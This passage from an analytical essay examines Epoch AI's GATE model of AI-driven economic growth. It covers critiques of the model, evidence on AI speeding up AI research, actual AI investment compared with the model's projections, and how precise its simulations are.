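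Leaving out AI's contribution to AI research is more serious. Software growth of 70% a year makes a given amount of hardware ten times as useful every 4.3 years. If AI doubled that growth to 140%, the same gain would take 2.6 years. Automation in GATE depends on effective compute, so faster research could make automation happen considerably earlier.

This is the core of Greenblatt's criticism. In his review, published as Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that he couldn't tell how GATE handled the most important questions about an AI takeoff. He asked how returns to software research fall near technical limits, how AI gets better at research as training runs grow, and whether AI could speed up the building of chip factories. As far as he could tell, the model's assumptions on these points were "fatal". He also noted that GATE doesn't separate computing for research experiments from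 computing for training and running models, although he thought experiments used more than either.

Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper. GATE does slow research down near assumed limits, but he is right about the other two questions. The research equations and the cost of rapidly expanding hardware stay the same as AI becomes more capable, so no choice of parameters can fully make up for the missing loop.

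### Which links work in 2026

In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper they wrote with seven others on AI that improves itself. They say the most uncertain part of this feedback loop is the effect of better models on algorithmic progress. They write that shortages of data, computing or experiments could make an acceleration die out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

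METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would mean AI had raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

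METR's estimate is very uncertain. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details might help other companies accelerate, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

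Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. Users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold increase in research labour would speed up progress only 2.7-fold in GATE with a λ of 0.4, before counting any bottlenecks.

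OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. It also reports uneven automation, with agents succeeding at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the increase since March might come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

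Coming up with new ideas is still a weak link. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Agents at OpenAI also rarely did high-level planning between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

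According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many evaluations have found that agents can make progress on research tasks when success is easy to check. But in the article's two case studies, agents wrote papers on open-ended research questions, and reviewers rejected both.

Agents do much better when the method already exists. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The same article reports Anthropic's claim that, between major changes of approach, people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. If so, Anthropic's research may now be limited mostly by the rare ideas that change the approach.

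Spending gives a rough estimate of s, because s should equal AI's share of research costs in a company that minimises its costs. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. If a researcher costs $4,000 per working day and experiments cost nothing, AI's share is 37.5%. With a λ/φ of 1.25, the software loop has a strength of 0.47. For researchers at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 worth a day, the strength would be 1.06. Both strengths are probably too high, since they are based on list prices and leave out the cost of computing for experiments.

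The trend is more informative than the level. If AI could do only a fixed set of research tasks, weak links would make its share of costs fall as it became more plentiful. Instead, the median researcher's use of AI rose by 62% in a month, which suggests that AI is taking over new tasks quickly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* could eventually provide a better measure. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

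Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, puts the loop much further below the threshold. He estimates it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts L at 0.1 to 0.2. He still expects very rapid progress, but says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

Nearly all this evidence concerns software research inside AI companies. Hardware also seems to help software research, since experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August as computing power and the use of agents increased. There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up chip research. With the documentation's values, letting AI do another 10% of hardware research would add 0.52 to L, as much as letting it do another 42% of software research. But a better chip design adds no computing power until the chips are made and installed, so hardware research would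 strengthen the loop more slowly than software research.

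## How much do the three additions change the projections when combined?

Potlogea and Ho compared GATE's default run with one that uses all three additions. In the modified run, the research wedge (ξ) is 10 and workers do not move between tasks. Investors think it equally likely that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks and that it will eventually be able to do all of them.

World output in the modified run grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, whereas in the default run growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12% rate to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century, although here the whole world is growing that fast. Growth in the modified run still becomes explosive around full automation.

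So the add-ons cut growth roughly in half in the middle of the transition but don't prevent an explosion at the end.

### Why growth slows in the middle but not at the end

Investor uncertainty can't directly explain the 12% figure, because it ends once AI gets past 30% of tasks. The slower growth at 40% must therefore come from workers who can't change tasks, the wedge, and capital and hardware that the planner didn't build while it was still uncertain.

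A rough calculation suggests that immobility matters most. Suppose effective training compute grows tenfold every two years, which is the trend Epoch AI used to set GATE's FLOP gap. Under the default automation function, AI then becomes able to do another 7.6% of all tasks each year. If AI labour is unlimited on those tasks and other capital is fixed, the output formulas for the two labour settings give these growth rates (continuously compounded), where f is the share of tasks AI can do:

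no movement: growth = 7.6% / (1 − f)

free movement: growth = 1.65 × 7.6% / (1 − f)

The table converts these into ordinary yearly growth.

| Tasks AI can do | Growth, free movement | Growth, no movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 23% | 13% |
| 60% | 37% | 21% |
| 80% | 87% | 46% |

These figures are close to the published ones. The match is partly luck, because the simulations also include growing capital, which raises growth, and limited AI labour, which lowers it. But it shows that immobility alone could account for most of the slowdown. If workers can move freely, growth in this calculation passes 30% a year once AI can do about 52% of tasks, compared with about 71% if they can't.

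The formula also shows why the explosion still happens with all three additions. When few tasks still need people, a steady pace of automation removes a growing fraction of those tasks each year. By then, investors are no longer uncertain, and the wedge slows progress in chips and software by only about 5%. None of the additions changes how much automation a given amount of compute allows, and under GATE's defaults even the existing trend in compute allows a lot of automation.

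The effect of the missing capital is harder to predict. Less capital lowers output, but a planner who has just learned that full automation is coming will rush to build the capital it had put off building, which raises growth for a while. Doubt may also delay automation itself. Comparing growth rates at a given share of tasks automated can't show this delay, because growth at 40% could be 12% whether the economy gets there in five years or fifteen.

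### The future in which AI stalls

Investors in the modified run see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, but the simulation only follows the future in which it does. Simulating the other future would also be useful, because it could describe a world in which AI does most computer-based work and robots never become good enough to do the rest. Matthew Barnett estimates that people could do 34% of US job tasks remotely, which is close to the 30% limit.

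With unlimited AI labour and fixed capital, raising the share of automated tasks from 10%, GATE's starting point, to 30% would increase output by 29% if workers can't change tasks and by 51% if they can. Spread over ten years, that adds about 2.5% or 4.2% a year to growth, after which the boost ends. This would be a historic boom, but far short of explosive growth. Anyone who shares the beliefs of the investors in the modified run should therefore give explosive growth only a 50% chance.

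### Combinations without published results

Three switches allow eight combinations. Potlogea and Ho give results for four of them, and they don't give the same results for each.

| Add-ons in use | AI investment in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% of GWP | Can pass 20% at 30% of tasks, and 30% at 50–70% |
| Wedge | Barely changed | Not reported |
| Wedge and uncertainty | About 15% of GWP | Not reported |
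| All three | Not reported | 12% at 40% of tasks, explosive around full automation |
| Uncertainty only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Labour only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Labour and wedge | Not reported | Not reported |
| Labour and uncertainty | Not reported | Not reported |

Since the wedge alone hardly affects investment, uncertainty probably causes most of the fall from 24% to 15%. But adding up the effects of individual add-ons won't give the missing results. Suppose one add-on halves what the planner expects hardware to be worth, and another reduces it by a third. Under GATE's cost formula, the first would cut hardware spending by about 60% and the second by about 42%. These cuts add up to more than 100%, but the two add-ons together would reduce the expected value of hardware by two thirds and spending by about 77%.

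The add-ons can also strengthen each other's effects. In the example above, immobility reduces the gain in output after a stall from 51% to 29%, but it doesn't reduce the gain from full automation for a given amount of capital and compute. A planner who is sure of full automation therefore loses only some of the early returns, while a planner in doubt also loses part of the value the hardware would have if AI stalled. First-year investment with all three add-ons is probably the most useful number that Potlogea and Ho left out, and it could be well below 15% of GWP.

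### World growth in 2025 and 2026

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In GATE's default run, growth is 23% in 2027.

The war in the Middle East explains very little of this difference. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz lowers growth this year by about 0.3 percentage points, after accounting for the other supplies countries found. Official statistics may also miss part of the AI boom. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that they understate US growth by about 0.3 points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. That gap could widen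 to 2 points by 2028. Including it would nearly double the US growth rate but still leave it far below GATE's projection.

These figures are strong evidence against the default run's timing. They are a much weaker test of the claim that growth would reach 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, because nobody has measured what share AI can do today. AI is also raising growth differently today than it does in GATE, where growth comes from the work AI does. The IMF's upgrades reflect spending on equipment and went mainly to countries that are building AI infrastructure or supplying the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia.

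### Investment in 2025 and 2026

Investment is a better test, since GATE's planner starts spending heavily in the first year. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that the world will spend $800 billion on AI and data centres in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a lower figure for the first quarter, partly because Epoch AI includes spending on computers only where it exceeds the earlier trend.

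| Measure of AI investment | Share of output |
|---|---|
| GATE's default run, world, 2025 | 24% |
| GATE with wedge and uncertainty, world, 2025 | About 15% |
| TS Lombard, world, 2026 (compared with GATE's initial GWP) | 0.7% |
| TS Lombard, United States, 2026 | About 2% |
| Juniewicz, United States, first quarter of 2026 | About 0.8% |

As a share of output, the default planner invests about 33 times as much as the world actually does. With the wedge and uncertainty, it still invests about 20 times as much.

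Actual spending is rising quickly, though. GATE's developers put it at about $200 billion in 2024, so it has roughly quadrupled in two years, although the two figures differ in what they include. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach 15% of world output around 2031. That would require a new source of money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, whereas GATE's planner can direct any share of world output to AI.

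The planner's budget also looks odd next to the world's total saving, which *GATE* puts at about 27% of output. By the model's own figures, nearly all of that saving goes to replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Spending another 24% of output on AI would mean letting ordinary capital run down, cutting consumption sharply, or both.

### Are the additions too weak?

GATE's cost formula gives a rough estimate of how much less real investors must value AI hardware than the planner does. If all AI investment went to hardware, a fall in spending from 24% to 15% of output would mean that the planner valued the last unit of hardware about 30% less. For spending to be as low as 0.7% of output, investors would have to value the last unit at about 7% of what the default planner does.

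Stronger versions of the existing add-ons could produce this large difference. If investors saw a 50% chance that new hardware would turn out to be worthless, and expected to keep 15% of its value otherwise, they would value it at 7.5% of what it is worth to the planner. Keeping only 15% isn't implausible, given Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that leading developers' revenue was about a fifteenth of generative AI's total benefit. But GATE's wedge can't represent this, because it doesn't apply to hardware.

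If this is the main explanation, investors are behaving sensibly given what they can keep, and the world may be investing too little. Potlogea and Ho lean towards this explanation but admit they can't identify the main cause of the gap. They also suggest that investors may dislike bets with unknown odds, assume the future will be like the past, or copy each other.

The rapid rise in spending since 2024 is consistent with investors having been too cautious before, but also with their spending too much now. The gap is evidence of underinvestment only if GATE is roughly right about the value of automation and how soon it could arrive.

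### Are other constraints missing?

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin mainly question whether the economy could keep up with AI. Fradkin points out that it takes time to build houses, run clinical trials and settle political disputes. Companies may also spend years reorganising before AI raises their output, so some of the work behind future growth could already be under way without showing up in GDP.

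Slow adoption could reduce growth more than all three additions. Suppose companies start using AI for only another 2% of tasks each year, however capable it becomes. When AI is doing 40% of tasks, the same formulas imply that automation would add 3.4% a year to output if workers couldn't move, and 5.7% if they could. Adoption has clearly begun, since one in five of the 1,106 employed Americans surveyed by Epoch AI and Ipsos said that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. But the result doesn't show how much of their work this is.

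Physical work is another gap. Benzell argues that full automation would mean replacing almost all of today's capital with a different kind, and Fradkin compares this to the slow switch to electric cars. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE*, attributes the model's unrealistic first-year investment partly to its lack of robots.

Governments could also slow or prevent automation. A law that permanently reserved a fifth of tasks for people would act like an 80% ceiling on automation, which GATE users can already set. Licensing rules and safety checks would act more like slow adoption, which GATE can't represent, and Benzell wants the model to include a setting for them. Such rules probably matter most while AI is only moderately better than today's, which is also the period for which policymakers most need projections. Investors would become more cautious even if they only expected such rules or special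 taxes on AI profits.

Market power could have a similar effect. A company with few competitors may earn more by selling a limited amount of AI labour at a high price than by selling as much as it can. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that, for this reason, GATE may overstate how fast the digital workforce would grow.

Even with strong competition, companies may not have enough hardware to use AI for everything it can do. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used the most advanced models. If each agent worked at human speed but around the clock, it would do the work of about four people, so together they would add between 4% and 20% to the labour of GATE's 3.6 billion workers. Output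 would then rise by between 2.5% and 13% in total, even if AI could do 40% of tasks. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so the limit depends on how good those models become. GATE already accounts for this constraint by including the cost of expanding hardware quickly, but its version may be too loose.

Finally, GATE's economy produces a single good. *GATE* notes that bottlenecks could be worse if people want several goods together and some are harder to automate than others. Suppose people always buy two goods in equal amounts. Productivity grows by 30% a year for one and 2% for the other, and they initially take the same amount of labour to produce. Output grows by 14% in the first year, but ten years later it grows by only about 4% a year because nearly all the labour goes into the good with slower productivity growth. GATE has the same bottleneck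 effect between tasks. It disappears there at full automation, but between goods it could persist if some of them still depended on something scarce, such as land in a popular city.

### Are the parameters wrong?

Benzell found that even the most pessimistic settings give 10% growth in 2030, which suggests that GATE's permitted ranges are too narrow. The automation function is the most likely source of the problem, because it determines when growth takes off.

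Better estimates could also make the projections more extreme. GATE's defaults for hardware and software together make effective compute about 2.2 times cheaper each year. Epoch AI later found that the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The two rates measure different things, and GATE's developers chose a slower one because they expected progress on general work to lag behind progress on narrow tests. If they were too cautious, correcting the parameter would make automation arrive earlier in the model and widen the gap between GATE's projections and the actual economy.

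Benzell would also replace the planner's saving decisions with a saving rate that users choose. He argues that full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and that governments can change national saving by running deficits. At a fixed rate close to the current one, the default plan would be possible only if the world stopped maintaining much of its other capital.

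### When should a modeller stop adding constraints?

Potlogea and Ho's worry about forcing the model to produce a particular answer applies to these further constraints too. They also point out that GATE's critics disagree about which way it errs, since some AI researchers think it is far too conservative.

They conclude only that it would be a mistake to be more than 99% confident either way about whether growth above 30% a year is possible this century. Most of the criticism is compatible with this, since a shortage of robots or slow adoption could delay such growth by decades without ruling it out.

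Constraints supported by separate evidence belong in the model, even though the worry about assuming the answer is reasonable. A modeller could estimate how quickly companies adopted earlier technologies, fix that speed before running the model, and accept whatever growth results. It is also fine to check a model against current investment, since a constraint that brings first-year spending closer to reality might still leave growth explosive in 2040. Criticism of GATE from both sides doesn't show that the truth is in the middle, because the model could underestimate how fast research will move while overestimating the speed of everything else.

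In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell suggests that when plausible-looking numbers combine to give an absurd result, either the world should prepare for an explosion or some of the numbers are wrong. He thinks Epoch AI's researchers were too quick to draw the first conclusion. Neither he nor Fradkin considers GATE a good forecasting tool, but Fradkin values it for stating technologists' assumptions clearly enough for economists to dispute them.

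### How precise are the simulations?

GATE's software searches for the planner's best plan by gradient descent, starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to raise welfare. The search can end at a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than a very different one. *GATE* describes two checks for this error. In the first, the software searches for a much simpler plan, with one set of decisions for each phase of automation. If the simpler plan gives higher welfare, the main solution is not the best plan. In the second, the software finds a plan using a different welfare formula for very high consumption, then tests whether that plan gives higher welfare than the main solution under the original formula.

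The second check is useful because welfare hardly changes once people are very rich. At the default risk aversion, a household that consumes 100 times as much as today values an extra dollar only 0.13% as much. Late in a simulation, a good plan and a mediocre one therefore give almost the same welfare, so the software has little basis for choosing between them. The developers advise particular caution with risk aversion, the substitution parameter and the FLOP gap, because extreme values can make the results unstable.

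Even a correct plan gives only approximate growth rates, because the software divides the range of tasks into 100 steps. When AI can do 40% of tasks and workers can't move, one more step raises output by about 1.7%, so growth in a single year could be off by one or two percentage points unless the software smooths between steps. That error is too small to explain the difference between 12% and 20%.

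The size of the explosive growth at the end is less certain. Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are probably poor near full automation and after it. For example, the model's planner stops training AI once it can do every human task, although better systems might still be valuable. The direction of the result is more reliable, because none of the three additions stops investment from expanding labour and capital together once AI can do every task.
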